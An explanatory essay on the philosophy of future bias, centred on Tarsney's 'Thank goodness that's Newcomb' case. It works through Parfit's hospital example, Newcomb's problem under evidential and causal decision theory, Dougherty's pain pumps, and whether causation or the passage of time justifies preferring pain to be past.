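# "Thank Goodness That's Newcomb": Past Pain, Future Pain and Rational Choice

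## Why we prefer pain to be over, and why this seemed irrelevant to choice

Future bias is the tendency to give more weight to one's future pleasures and pains than to past ones. Someone with this bias would rather have a dental operation behind her than ahead of her, perhaps even if the past operation was more painful. Philosophers disagree about whether this preference is rational, but many have supposed that it makes no difference to what anyone should do, since nobody can change past pains. Tarsney (2017), in *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, disputes that the bias is irrelevant to choice, using a thought experiment in which someone must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future. The title combines Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction, with a remark about relief by the logician Arthur Prior.

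### Relief and dates

In *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), Prior was arguing with a fellow philosopher, N. L. Wilson, about tense. Wilson held that an everyday sentence such as "the leaf is green" leaves out a date, and that the complete sentence would have a tenseless verb and a date. On that view, "was", "is" and "will be" are conveniences that a careful speaker could do without.

Prior's counterexample is the remark "Thank goodness that's over!", which people make when an ordeal ends and which everyone understands even if nobody present remembers the date. Even if they say it on 15 June 1954, they are hardly thankful that the ordeal ends on 15 June 1954. That fact held equally a week earlier, when they were dreading the ordeal, and it gave them no relief then. Prior also considered whether the speaker might be thankful that the ordeal ends at the same time as her remark, and asked,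 "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?" He concluded that the tensed sentence expresses something that no tenseless sentence with a date can convey.

Prior was making a point about language, but later philosophers used it to test theories of time. According to the A-theory, time really passes, so that one moment is objectively present and later moments become present in turn. According to the B-theory, events are only earlier or later than one another, with no objective present and no passage. On this view, the word "now" marks the speaker's position in time much as "here" marks her position in space. If we are relieved that the pain is past, and the B-theory allows no pastness beyond the order of events, then the B-theory seems to leave out what relieves us.

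Hugh Mellor and Murray MacBeath worked out the usual B-theorist reply in the early 1980s. Mellor granted that no statement of dates means the same as "that's over", but pointed out that "that's over" is true whenever someone says it after the event, so the order of events is enough to make it true. MacBeath added that relief responds to the sufferer's belief that the pain is past, which the order of events also makes true. The reply explains how Prior's relief can rest on a true belief in a world where time does not pass, but it leaves open whether anyone has good reason to care so differently about two pains that differ only in their place in that order.

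### Parfit's patient

Hoerl (2015), in *Tense and the Psychology of Relief*, distinguishes relief that an unpleasant episode has ended from relief that things turned out better than they might have. Neither kind shows how much extra pain a person would accept to have it behind her. Finding that out requires a comparison, and philosophers have used the same one since Parfit presented it in *Rationality and Time*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in November 1983.

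Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where he has come for surgery that is perfectly safe and always works. Patients have to co-operate with the surgeon, so they cannot have an anaesthetic. Because the operation is so painful, they are afterwards given a drug that removes their memory of the last few hours. Parfit does not know whether he has had his operation. His nurse knows the facts about two patients but cannot remember which one he is. One had ten hours of surgery yesterday, and the other will have one hour of surgery later today. While the nurse goes to find out, Parfit hopes that he is the first patient, even though that patient suffered ten times as much as the second will. He thinks most people in his place would hope so too.

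The amnesia makes the two patients' situations comparable. A patient with an hour of surgery ahead believes that he will suffer and can imagine to some extent how bad it will be, but he has nothing like a memory of it. If the other patient could remember his ten hours, the memory might itself be painful, or might be oddly painless, and either would complicate the comparison. With the drug, each patient has only a belief and his imagination to go on, and the beliefs differ in tense and in the number of hours. The coming hour still matters to the patient who faces it, even though he will forget it. Parfit compares him to a man who knows that he is about to die and then learns that his death will be painful. That man has every reason to mind the pain, though he will never remember it.

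Parfit added a case that doesn't involve a drug, for readers who still distrust the drug. In this version, he remembers suffering for a long time yesterday, but not for how many hours. Either he had five hours of pain and is finished, or he had two hours and has one more to come. He again hopes for the first, even though it means five hours of pain in total rather than three.

Hare (2013), in *Time – The Emotional Asymmetry*, gives what has become the standard definition of future bias. A person is future-biased when, other things being equal, she would rather have bad things in the past than in the future, and good things in the future than in the past. Suhler and Callender (2012), in *Thank Goodness that Argument is Over*, and Tarsney call this the "temporal value asymmetry". Because the definition applies only when other things are equal, a person could satisfy it and still use timing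 only to break ties. She would prefer an hour of past pain to an hour of future pain, but never two hours of past pain to one hour of future pain. Parfit's patient has a stronger bias, since he prefers a longer pain in the past to a shorter one in the future.

A single number can express how strong. Let the past weight, w, be how much a unit of past pain counts against a unit of future pain. If P is the pain a person has already suffered and F the pain still to come, and if an hour of surgery is as bad as any other hour, then what she minds about her situation is

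F + w × P.

A time-neutral person has w = 1, meaning she gives a pain the same weight whether it is past or future. Parfit describes such a man, Timeless, who is as distressed to be reminded of a month of agony long ago as to learn that such a month lies ahead. Absolute future bias is w = 0, which *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* defines as completely discounting the value of past events when forming preferences. Parfit reported that he was close to this himself. The worst suffering he could remember had lasted three days in 1979, and reminding himself of it did not distress him at all.

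Between those ends, the two hospital cases have different thresholds. In the first, the patient compares 10w with 1, so he will hope for the ten hours only if w, the weight he gives past pain, is below one tenth. In the second, he compares 5w with 2w + 1, so he will hope for the five hours if w is below one third. Someone with a past weight of 0.2 would therefore agree with Parfit in the second case but not in the first. Psychologists have since tried to find out how much weight people actually give past pain.

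The bias also applies only to some events. Hare found that he wanted his own pains and embarrassments behind him, but did not care whether a dreaded football result was in the immediate past or future. His attitude to his daughter's dental surgery depended on where she was. Sitting at her bedside, he would want it to be over, even if that meant more pain. If she were out of reach at a distant retreat, he would simply want her to suffer less. Like most of the literature, Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, considers only a person's own pleasures and pains. He also considers only "pure" time bias, a concern with when an experience happens that is not explained by something else, such as greater uncertainty about the distant future. The same restrictions suit Tarsney's argument.

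### Newcomb's problem

The other half of Tarsney's title refers to Newcomb's problem in decision theory, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual form. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the prediction was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this.

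| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything it is evidence for. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice people make. Taking one box is then strong evidence that the million is there, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the million is missing, and the expected payoff is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. So EDT favours taking one box, as it would with any predictor right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

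Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, ignoring what the act merely indicates. The predictor has finished, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. Her probability p that it contains the million is therefore the same for both acts. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

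Defenders of EDT point out that people who take one box tend to leave richer. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem is set up to reward irrationality, and that even someone who leaves with a million would have had $1,001,000 had she taken both boxes. The dispute continues. It arises because an act can be evidence about something earlier that it does not cause, and this is the feature of the problem that matters for future bias.

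### A preference with no work to do

Future bias appears to make no difference to ordinary choices. Suppose a woman can do either A or B, and her acts affect only what comes later. The pain she has already suffered is then the same amount, P, whichever she does. If w is the weight she gives past pain, she is comparing the future pain from A plus w × P with the future pain from B plus w × P. The past term cancels, so a time-neutral person and an absolutely future-biased one who are otherwise alike will make the same choice.

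Bias towards the near future is different, because we can act on it. A patient may be able to postpone an hour of pain today by accepting ten hours next year, but he cannot exchange it for ten hours yesterday. *Bias Towards the Future*, a survey of the philosophical and experimental work, gives this contrast as one explanation of why philosophers long criticised the preference for nearer pleasures without asking whether their criticisms also applied to future bias.

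Hume anticipates part of this idea in the *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he asks why the past affects us less than an equally distant future. He finds this easy to explain for the will, since no action of ours can alter the past and so it never moves us to act. He explains the passions separately. He thinks the imagination moves easily forward in time but with difficulty backward, so an event a short way back makes a fainter impression than one a short way ahead. Hume therefore supports the claim that the past plays no role in choice, but not the further claim that this explains why we care less about past pain.

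Parfit accepted that his patient could not act on his preference, but thought a preference may be rational or irrational even if it never leads to an act. People can want things that nobody could bring about. The Pythagoreans, he noted, wanted the square root of two to be a rational number.

Chappell (2007), in *Preferring Pains to be Past*, a blog post about Parfit's argument, drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same premise. If we cannot affect the past, "there is no genuinely possible choice in which the preference could be revealed", and it is hard to see what the preference amounts to beyond the relief a patient feels on hearing that his operation is over. Chappell allowed that we can perhaps imagine an impossible choice, with a time machine or with a God who foresaw today's prayer and arranged yesterday accordingly (Parfit also mentioned the prayer). But he suspected that our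 intuitions about such a choice would mislead us. We are used to thinking of the past as settled, and we know that we got through it, so moving a pain into the past can feel like making it vanish. In the imagined case, somebody would still have gone through those extra hours of pain, and Chappell doubted that the exchange would look so attractive to anyone who kept that vividly in mind.

There was already some reason to doubt that future bias is completely irrelevant to choice. Tom Dougherty argued in 2011 that a person who is both future-biased and averse to risk will accept a series of offers that together leave her with an extra minute of pain and nothing in return. But each offer changes only pain that is still in the future when she accepts it. She never trades an hour of pain tomorrow for several hours of pain yesterday, the exchange that Parfit's patient would welcome and that Chappell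 could find only in impossible cases. Tarsney looks for this exchange in a choice like Newcomb's, where a person's action is evidence of what she has already suffered.

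## Tarsney's case: more pain in the past or less pain in the future

Tarsney published his paper in *Analysis* in October 2017 (volume 77, issue 4, pages 750–759). He argues that future bias "can have consequences for the rationality of actions as well as attitudes". He later adapted the paper's thought experiment for a survey with Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton, published as *Future bias in action* (2020). The story and numbers below come from the survey version.

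### The last shock

Aliens called the Predictors have abducted a woman and, out of scientific curiosity, given her a long series of painful electric shocks. She soon lost count of the shocks, which went on for several days. The Predictors now regret this and are about to let her go. They will repair any physical damage and give her a pill that reverses any psychological trauma but leaves her memories intact. Before she leaves, they offer her one more shock, which she is free to refuse.

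She has a reason to consider accepting the last shock. The Predictors tell her that they predicted her answer before the experiment began, and that they are extremely good at predicting what people do. They shocked her exactly 10,000 times if they foresaw that she would accept, and 10,100 times if they foresaw that she would refuse.

| | Prediction: she accepts | Prediction: she refuses |
|---|---|---|
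| She accepts | 10,000 past shocks, 1 future shock | 10,100 past shocks, 1 future shock |
| She refuses | 10,000 past shocks, none in future | 10,100 past shocks, none in future |

The repairs and the pill ensure that the past shocks have no later consequences. Without them, even someone who cared only about the future might accept the last shock, hoping that she had fewer injuries to live with.

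In the survey, the Predictors also have a time machine. After the woman chooses, one of them travels back a week and reports her choice, so her choice causally determines how many shocks she has had. The time machine suited the survey, which was about whether people care more about past pain when they can affect it. Without it, the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, because her choice is evidence of how many shocks she has had but does not affect the number.

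### What the evidence is worth

Let p be the probability that the prediction was right, whichever choice she makes. If she accepts, the number of past shocks she should expect is 10,100 − 100p. If she refuses, it is 10,000 + 100p. Counting each shock as one unit of pain, and multiplying the past shocks by w as in the hospital cases, the two choices come to:

accepting: 1 + w × (10,100 − 100p)

refusing: w × (10,000 + 100p)

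Someone who follows EDT, and so treats her choice as news about the past, should accept when the first sum is smaller, which means when

100 × (2p − 1) × w > 1.

Suppose the Predictors are right 99 times in 100. Refusing then indicates 98 more past shocks on average than accepting does, so she should accept if her past weight is above 1/98, or about 0.0102.

| Past weight | Accepting | Refusing | Verdict under EDT |
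|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (time-neutral) | 10,002 | 10,099 | Accept |
| w = 0.05 | 501.05 | 504.95 | Accept |
| w = 0 (absolutely future-biased) | 1 | 0 | Refuse |

The time-neutral woman and the absolutely biased one have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory, but they choose differently. The Predictors don't have to be nearly infallible. A time-neutral person should accept if the Predictors are right more than 50.5 per cent of the time, and someone with a past weight of 0.05 should accept if the Predictors are right more than 60 per cent of the time.

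The middle row shows that only a nearly absolute bias changes the choice in this version. A woman with a past weight of 0.05 would hope to be Parfit's ten-hour patient, yet she accepts the shock, because 98 past shocks matter as much to her as 4.9 future ones. A milder bias would be enough if fewer past shocks were at stake. If the Predictors had given only ten extra shocks to the people they expected to refuse, the threshold would be about 0.102, and the same woman would refuse.

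The calculation treats every shock as equally bad. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* questions this assumption, since a person who has already had thousands of shocks might hardly notice a few more, but would certainly notice the one still to come. If the 100 extra shocks together added less pain than the last one, even a time-neutral person should refuse. But the last shock also follows thousands of others, so it is not obvious that she would notice it more. Using small numbers easily avoids the problem. In an example from the same paper, experimenters can reach the past by time travel, and a person chooses between seven units of pain yesterday and five units yesterday plus one tomorrow. She should take tomorrow's pain if her past weight is above one half.

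The woman also has to have lost count. Let a be her probability that she had 10,100 shocks if she refuses, and b her probability that she had 10,100 if she accepts. The general condition for accepting under EDT is

100 × (a − b) × w > 1.

If she had counted the shocks, a and b would both be 1 or both be 0. Her choice would then give her no evidence about the past, and she should refuse however much weight she gives past pain. But she does not need to have amnesia like Parfit's patient. She is more like the man in his other example, who remembers that he suffered yesterday but not for how many hours.

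The case would also work if she had a rough impression of the number of shocks. Suppose her memory of those days is ten times as likely if she had 10,000 shocks as if she had 10,100. If the Predictors are right 99 times in 100, a is then about 0.908 and b about 0.001, so the threshold for w rises only from 0.0102 to 0.0110. A time-neutral woman should refuse only if her memory were nearly 10,000 times as likely with 10,000 shocks as with 10,100.

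### If she follows causal decision theory

Someone who follows CDT considers only what her choice will cause. The Predictors have already given the past shocks, so if she is sure she cannot affect the past, her probability q that there were 10,100 of them is the same for both choices. The expected weighted total is 1 + w × (10,000 + 100q) if she accepts and w × (10,000 + 100q) if she refuses. Refusing is better by one shock whatever w is, so her future bias makes no difference to what she does.

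Whether the woman is time-neutral or future-biased could still affect how she feels about her choice. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a study of how people respond to Newcomb's problem, describes the causal decision theorist James Joyce's distinction between an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, and its "efficacy", its value as a choice. A time-neutral woman who follows CDT will refuse the shock but be sorry that she is refusing, because her refusal suggests that she has had an extra hundred shocks. An absolutely future-biased woman will refuse without this regret.

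If the argument depended on EDT, as this suggests, that would be a serious limitation. In a survey of philosophers that the same study cites, about 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem, the choice EDT recommends, and about 40 per cent favoured taking both. But Tarsney addresses followers of CDT in a footnote on page 752. According to *Bias Towards the Future*, a survey article he co-wrote, future bias can matter to them too, provided they regard retrocausation (causation of an earlier event by a later one) as epistemically possible, meaning that what they know does not rule it out.

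Let r be her credence that her choice fixes the number of past shocks, in the way the Predictors described. With probability r, then, accepting prevents 100 shocks, and otherwise it has no effect on the past. CDT counts this possible effect like any other, so she should accept when

100 × r × w > 1.

At r = 0.02, a time-neutral woman weighs two expected past shocks against one future shock, and accepts. A woman who gives past pain a weight of 0.05 counts those two past shocks as a tenth of a shock, and refuses. Both are causal decision theorists who think it 98 per cent likely that they cannot affect the past. They disagree about what to do because they have different attitudes to past pain.

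The credence this requires depends on the stakes. With 100 extra shocks, a time-neutral person needs r to be above 1 per cent, and someone with a past weight of 0.05 needs it to be above 20 per cent. With a million extra shocks, a credence of just over one in a million would be enough for the time-neutral person. So mere epistemic possibility is enough for some version of the case, but not for every version. Someone whose credence in retrocausation is exactly zero will refuse in all of them.

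It would not be strange for someone dealing with the Predictors to have a small credence in backward causation, because the Predictors' success needs explaining. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* found that most people took one box in its first study but both boxes in its second, which did more to rule out backward causation. The researchers think this difference explains the change. If they are right, some people facing a good enough predictor suspect that their choice affects the earlier prediction.

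### Why the original Newcomb problem does not have this effect

The prediction in Newcomb's problem is also in the past, but the agent will spend any money from the opaque box after choosing. A future-biased person therefore gives a million dollars its full weight, and there is no past pleasure or pain for w to multiply. In Tarsney's case, the prediction has already had its painful effects by the time the agent chooses.

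| | Newcomb's problem | The last shock (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, time-neutral | Take one box | Accept |
| EDT, absolutely future-biased | Take one box | Refuse |
| CDT, time-neutral, no credence in retrocausation | Take both boxes | Refuse |
| CDT, absolutely future-biased | Take both boxes | Refuse |

The two arguments for ignoring the past can sound alike, but they make different claims. People who take both boxes argue that an agent can't affect what is already in them, while people who defend future bias argue that she shouldn't care about pain that is over. An absolutely future-biased follower of EDT rejects the first argument and accepts the second. She takes one box from the Newcomb predictor, and she refuses the last shock even though she regards her refusal as excellent evidence that she suffered more in the past.

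### What if she already knows what she is inclined to do?

One objection to using EDT here applies to Newcomb problems generally. The Predictors presumably based their prediction on something about the woman, such as her character or her attitude to pain. By the time she decides, she may have noticed which way she is inclined. From that inclination, she can already infer what they probably predicted, and acting on it may give her no further evidence. If so, a equals b once she takes her inclination into account, and EDT recommends refusing whatever her past weight. Decision theorists call this the tickle defence, because the agent is supposed to notice her inclination as a "tickle" before she acts.

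The defence works if the Predictors relied only on things that she can detect in herself. It fails if they can also foresee when people will act against their inclinations. Suppose that, among people who feel inclined to accept, 5 per cent of those who accept had 10,100 shocks, compared with 15 per cent of those who change their minds and refuse. Then a − b is only 0.10, and the threshold for w is 0.1. A time-neutral woman should still accept, but the woman with a past weight of 0.05, who accepted when the choice was better evidence, should now refuse. Weakening the evidence therefore makes milder degrees of future bias matter, until a − b falls to 0.01 or less and time-neutral and future-biased people no longer disagree.

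If the defence always worked completely, it would also lead followers of EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT and CDT would rarely disagree. Tarsney's argument would then need the footnote about retrocausation. An agent's inclinations do not help her in the retrocausal case, because a Predictor who travels back to report her choice reports what she did, not what she felt inclined to do.

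### Does it matter that the case is so strange?

Nobody is likely to meet the Predictors, but Tarsney claims only that future bias *can* affect what people should do, not that it often does. One coherent case is enough to show this. The woman with the Predictors is a counterexample to the view that, because choices are always about the future, attitudes to past pain could never bear on them.

Chappell's worry that our intuitions about choosing a past pain are unreliable also has less force here. The calculation starts from a person's past weight and derives what she should do under a particular decision theory, without relying on intuitions about whether it would be wise to accept or refuse. Unreliable intuitions might mislead us about which past weight is rational, but the choice would still depend on that weight.

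An everyday case is harder to find. Suppose that people who had long, painful illnesses as infants, which they no longer remember, grow up more reluctant to have injections. Agreeing to a useless injection would then be some evidence of a less painful infancy, so a time-neutral follower of EDT might seem to have a reason to agree. But she can feel her own reluctance, and once she takes that into account, her decision probably gives her little evidence about her infancy. The tickle defence is most convincing in familiar cases like this. The Predictors' unusual powers keep the choice informative, so it is hard to make the case less strange.

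### Pain pumps and regret

Philosophers have found other ways for future bias to affect action without a predictor. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, combines future bias with an aversion to risk. In Dougherty's example, a patient learns on Monday that she will have one of two equally likely courses of surgery. The early course is a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a one-hour operation on Thursday. The late course is a single three-hour operation on Thursday. Every operation is painful and leaves her with amnesia for several days, but she always knows what day it is because she has a calendar by her bed.

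On Monday all the pain is in the future, so the early course is the worse prospect, with five hours of pain rather than three. Someone offers her a pill called Help Early, which shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. The pill adds a minute to her expected pain but cuts the gap between the two outcomes from two hours to one. Dougherty assumes that she is "robustly risk averse", meaning that she will always accept some small increase in expected pain to narrow the gap. He supposes that a minute is small enough, so she takes the pill.

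On Wednesday she does not know whether she had an operation the day before. If she did, those four hours of pain are past, and because she is future-biased, she is now more worried about the late course. She is offered another pill, Help Late, which will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes on the late one. She takes this pill too, because it narrows the gap between her possible future pains without increasing her expected pain.

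| Minutes of pain | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 240 | 0 |
| Thursday, with no pills | 60 | 180 |
| Thursday, after Help Early | 31 | 211 |
| Thursday, after both pills | 61 | 181 |

Whichever course she is on, she has one more minute of pain than if she had taken neither pill, and has gained nothing. Dougherty calls her a "pain pump", after the "money pumps" that economists and philosophers use to show what is wrong with circular preferences. Knowing the plan in advance doesn't help her, because on each day she prefers to take the pill on offer whether or not she takes the other one. Her Monday and Wednesday selves are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

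Her bias does not have to be absolute. On Wednesday, having taken Help Early, she compares 240w + 31 minutes on the early course with 211 on the late one. Help Late narrows the gap between them if w is below 0.625. A time-neutral patient would refuse Help Late, because for her the early course is still worse and the pill would make it even worse. Dougherty's argument therefore applies to people with a much milder bias than the Predictors case does, with its 100 extra shocks.

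Dougherty's case, however, depends on a particular attitude to risk, while Tarsney's calculation does not. *Bias Towards the Future* points out that this attitude is harder to defend for pain than for money. People usually justify insurance by saying that each further dollar lost is worse than the one before, but in Dougherty's case every minute of pain is equally bad.

Dougherty lists four possible responses: a rational person could be a pain pump, risk aversion is irrational, future bias is irrational, or the two attitudes are acceptable separately but not together. He tentatively concludes that future bias is irrational. His patient endorses both her Monday preferences and her conflicting Wednesday preferences, and he thinks an agent who persists through time should act more coherently.

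*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* defends the view that the combination of future bias and risk aversion is at fault. It compares the pair to a set of circular preferences among foods, where each preference is fine by itself but nobody should have all of them. Dougherty had replied that we can see what is wrong with circular preferences, while there is no obvious reason why future bias and risk aversion should clash. The paper answers that no such reason is needed. On its view, a preference is irrational only if we can typically criticise a person for having it, and there is nothing to criticise in someone who is future-biased but not averse to risk. This is a reasonable defence of future bias against the charge of irrationality, but the bias still affects what the patient does. Whichever preference is to blame, she would have refused Help Late if she had been time-neutral.

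The case of the woman and the Predictors is not a pain pump in this sense. If she is absolutely future-biased and refuses the shock, she gets what she prefers at the time of choosing, even though she should expect about 97 more shocks over her life than if she had accepted. Dougherty's patient ends up with an extra minute of pain that she did not want on any day. Dougherty therefore also needs the premise that a rational person could not be exploited in this way, while Tarsney can show that the bias affects choice without first deciding whether it is rational.

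Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argued in 2015 that future bias leads to odd choices in people who want to avoid regret, by which they mean wishing one had chosen differently. In the version in *Bias Towards the Future*, Billy and Sally both want to ride a roller coaster but cannot go at the same time. If Billy goes first, once his ride is over he will wish he had gone second, since he would still have it to look forward to. If he goes second, he will never have this regret, so he has a reason to go second even though the ride is just as good either way.

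The argument becomes more troubling if Billy gives past pleasures no weight at all. He is offered a whole cookie now or slightly less than a whole one in an hour. He would regret choosing the whole cookie as soon as he had eaten it, but he would never regret waiting, because once he had finished the smaller cookie, both would be in the past and he would not care about either. So he waits an hour for less cookie. This result depends on w being exactly zero. If w were at all positive, he would end up wishing he had eaten the whole cookie, so he could not avoid regret by waiting.

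Greene and Sullivan grant that adults do not usually show these patterns of regret, but their claim is about what follows from the preferences, not how people behave. They assume that Billy has a reason to avoid foreseeable regret and does not also prefer to have his pleasures sooner. Tarsney needs neither assumption. The woman with the Predictors does not have to consider how she will later feel about her choice, because her options include the pain she may already have suffered.

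## Can causation or the passage of time justify the bias?

The Predictors are only the first half of Tarsney's argument. In the second half, Tarsney moves from the case to a conclusion about the philosophy of time. It has four premises:

1. Future bias can change which act is rational.
2. If it can, nobody can vindicate it as a useful heuristic (a rule of thumb) tied to the direction of causation.
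3. The two standard arguments that the bias is rational appeal to the direction of causation and to the passage of time.
4. According to the B-theory, time does not pass.

B-theorists who accept all four premises can't use either standard argument for the bias. Tarsney concludes that their theory has "substantial revisionary implications" for our attitudes to past and future experience. He is right to say only that the failure of the causal argument "suggests" this, because some third argument might support the bias, or the bias might be a preference that doesn't need an argument.

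The first premise holds for followers of EDT, and for followers of CDT who give some credence to retrocausation. Podgorski notes that followers of CDT who reject examples involving time travel will not be convinced by it. The other premises raise problems even if the first is true.

### How causation might explain the bias

Causal accounts of future bias appeal to B-theorists because causes normally come before their effects whether or not time passes. Paul Horwich suggested an evolutionary account of this kind in 1987, and James Maclaurin and Heather Dyke developed it in 2002. Suhler and Callender later combined it with findings from psychology.

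Natural selection would favour animals that mind future pains more than past ones. An animal that dreads a burn may pull away from the fire in time, but distress about yesterday's burn cannot prevent that burn and may distract the animal from the dangers ahead. Remembering what caused the burn is useful only because it helps the animal avoid the next one. *Explaining the Temporal Value Asymmetry* describes the same mechanism in terms of desire: a desire about the future, unlike one about the past, can help to bring about its own fulfilment. If relief comes from this mechanism, we don't need the passage of time to explain it. *Thank Goodness that Argument is Over* therefore presents its account as undercutting Prior's argument.

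An obvious objection is that we also care about future pains we cannot avoid. Someone who is certain to be tortured this afternoon will mind it far more than if it were already over, although she can do nothing about it in either case. Kristie Miller similarly argues that we would rather have a slightly greater pleasure that will come whatever we do than a slightly smaller one that is up to us.

A causal theorist can reply that the bias is only a rule of thumb. It is often hard to know which future pains are avoidable, and an animal that gave up too soon could die. It is much easier to tell which pains are past, and those are never avoidable. An animal that minds all future pains will sometimes suffer useless dread, but it will rarely miss a chance to escape.

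*Future bias in action* distinguishes two versions of this explanation. In the first, which the paper attributes to Maclaurin and Dyke and to Suhler and Callender, evolution fixed the bias in our emotions, much as it gave us a distaste for grass. Grass has little food value for humans, but we dislike it because it tastes bad, not because we believe it lacks food value. In the second, we have a more flexible tendency to care less about whatever we believe we cannot affect. The fixed version easily explains why we dread unavoidable pain, whereas the flexible version predicts that we will mind such pain less. The flexible version also predicts that people will care more about past pain if they think they can affect it, and experimenters have tested this prediction.

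### What a useful rule of thumb can justify

Both versions explain why the bias is useful, but a useful disposition can still produce preferences that nobody has reason to act on. Most people are better off fearing snakes, for example. But if someone offers a zoo visitor $100 to stand beside a snake's glass tank, the general usefulness of her fear is no reason to refuse.

Tarsney's case is a counterexample to the claim that the usefulness of future bias justifies the preference every time. Concern about past pain normally has no bearing on choice, but it does for the woman deciding about the last shock. If she knows that she has the bias only because the past is normally irrelevant to choice, she cannot give that irrelevance as her reason for refusing the shock. The case does not show that people would be better off without the bias, since they could go through life with it and never meet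 a Predictor.

A defender of the heuristic might answer that she made no mistake in following it, since by refusing she gets what she prefers. But a heuristic has to serve some further aim. If the aim is to have less pain over a whole life, refusing serves it badly. If the aim is only to have less pain from now on, future bias is the aim, not a heuristic for achieving it. The evolutionary story would then explain where the aim came from without showing that it is a good one.

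According to Podgorski, Tarsney finds it intuitively reasonable to refuse the shock. If this intuition is correct, it is even worse for the causal account, because refusing is then reasonable even when the causal reason for ignoring the past no longer applies. The second premise is therefore true if "vindicate" means showing that the preference is right wherever it occurs, but false if it means showing only that the disposition is worth having.

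The rule can also mislead people in more ordinary situations. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, points out that a buyer may be able to negotiate a lower price for a service already provided than for one still to come. Dougherty imagines a volunteer, Tom, who thinks he should give up five units of well-being for others this week. Each hour in a soup kitchen lowers his well-being by one unit, so he plans to work for five hours. Afterwards, his bias makes those five hours seem like a sacrifice of only one unit, so he decides that he owes four more hours. After those, his nine hours count as only 1.8 units, so he thinks he owes another 3.2 hours. If he continues in this way, his total approaches 25 hours.

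### Is the bias permissible when nothing depends on it?

Tom's story comes from a 2015 paper by Dougherty. In *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, Kauppinen accepts that Tom is irrational but thinks such examples count only against a bias that guides action. Under the principle he proposes, "Only Action Fixes Utility", someone who acts on the value she gives an outcome must keep giving it that value unless she learns something new about it. If she never acts on the value she gives a pain, she may value that pain differently once it is past.

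Kauppinen illustrates this with a patient who chooses on Monday between a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a two-hour one on Thursday, and sensibly chooses Thursday. On Wednesday she may be a little disappointed that the operation is still to come, but she should not wish she had chosen differently. If a nurse then tells her that she has already had the operation because of a clerical error, she may be relieved, because the outcome did not depend on her choice. Parfit's patient, who had no choice, may likewise hope to have already had the ten-hour operation.

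The Predictors' offer does not refute this view, because it falls under Kauppinen's exception. If the woman follows EDT, the weight she gives to past shocks helps to explain her choice, so she may no longer discount them. The principle requires only that she value the shocks consistently, not that she give them any particular weight. But she presumably minded them when they were in the future, so she cannot consistently give them no weight now. She should therefore accept the last shock. If she follows CDT and is certain that she can't affect the past, her bias does not help to explain her refusal, and she may keep it.

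Oddly, this allows the woman to be indifferent to her past shocks until she receives an offer, but requires her to count them in full when she has to choose. If the Predictors withdrew the offer before she answered, she could be indifferent again, although nothing about the shocks would have changed. Kauppinen's main rationale is that people should stand by their choices, but the woman did not choose her past shocks and has no earlier decision to stand by. The principle gives a clear answer in Tarsney's case, but it is less well motivated there than in the hospital case.

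Kauppinen compares the preference for past pain over future pain to a preference for chocolate over peppermint ice cream, which also has no deeper reason behind it and is not irrational. His defence does not rely on the passage of time or on a useful heuristic. A B-theorist who agreed with him could still be relieved that her pains were over, and would only need to set the bias aside in the rare choices it affects.

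### Does it help if time passes?

The third premise treats the passage of time as the main alternative to causation. On this view, future pains are approaching and will be present, while past pains are receding. The thought is natural, but philosophers have struggled to show that it justifies the bias. Parfit was already sceptical in 1984. Gal Yehezkel, whom *Future bias in action* quotes, argued in 2013 that saying future events are moving closer means only that they will be closer to the present in the future. It is just as true that past events were closer to the present in the past, and neither fact gives us a reason to care about some events rather than others.

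In *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, Karhu (2022) makes a similar complaint. Saying that a pain matters more because it will be present seems to be just another way of saying that it matters more because it is future.

An A-theorist might instead appeal to a difference in what exists. Podgorski considers the main versions of the theory and finds that most of them give no support to future bias:

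| Version of the A-theory | What exists | Would this favour future bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Only the present | No: past and future pains are equally unreal |
| Moving spotlight | Past, present and future, with the present special | No: past and future pains equally lack what is special |
| Growing block | Past and present | No: if anything, we should want our pleasures in the past, where they exist |
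| Shrinking block | Present and future | Perhaps, but hardly any philosophers hold this view |

Even the shrinking block theory has difficulty justifying the bias. If people feel only present experiences, nobody is feeling a future pain, even though it exists, so it is hard to see why it should matter more than a past one. Podgorski thinks these theories better support a bias towards the present, which philosophers have rarely discussed.

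Miller and Karhu independently used time travel to argue that the passage of time is not even what we care about. Miller compares a painful dental operation tomorrow with an equally painful one after the patient travels 300 years into the past, and expects people to mind both equally. In Podgorski's version, a patient can have one hour of surgery tomorrow or travel to the Middle Ages and have two hours there. It would be strange to choose the longer operation because it happened centuries ago. Karhu also describes the reverse case, in which someone who suffered ten hours of pain in her youth has since travelled back to the fourteenth century. Her pain is now centuries in the future, but it would not trouble her much more than if she had stayed at home.

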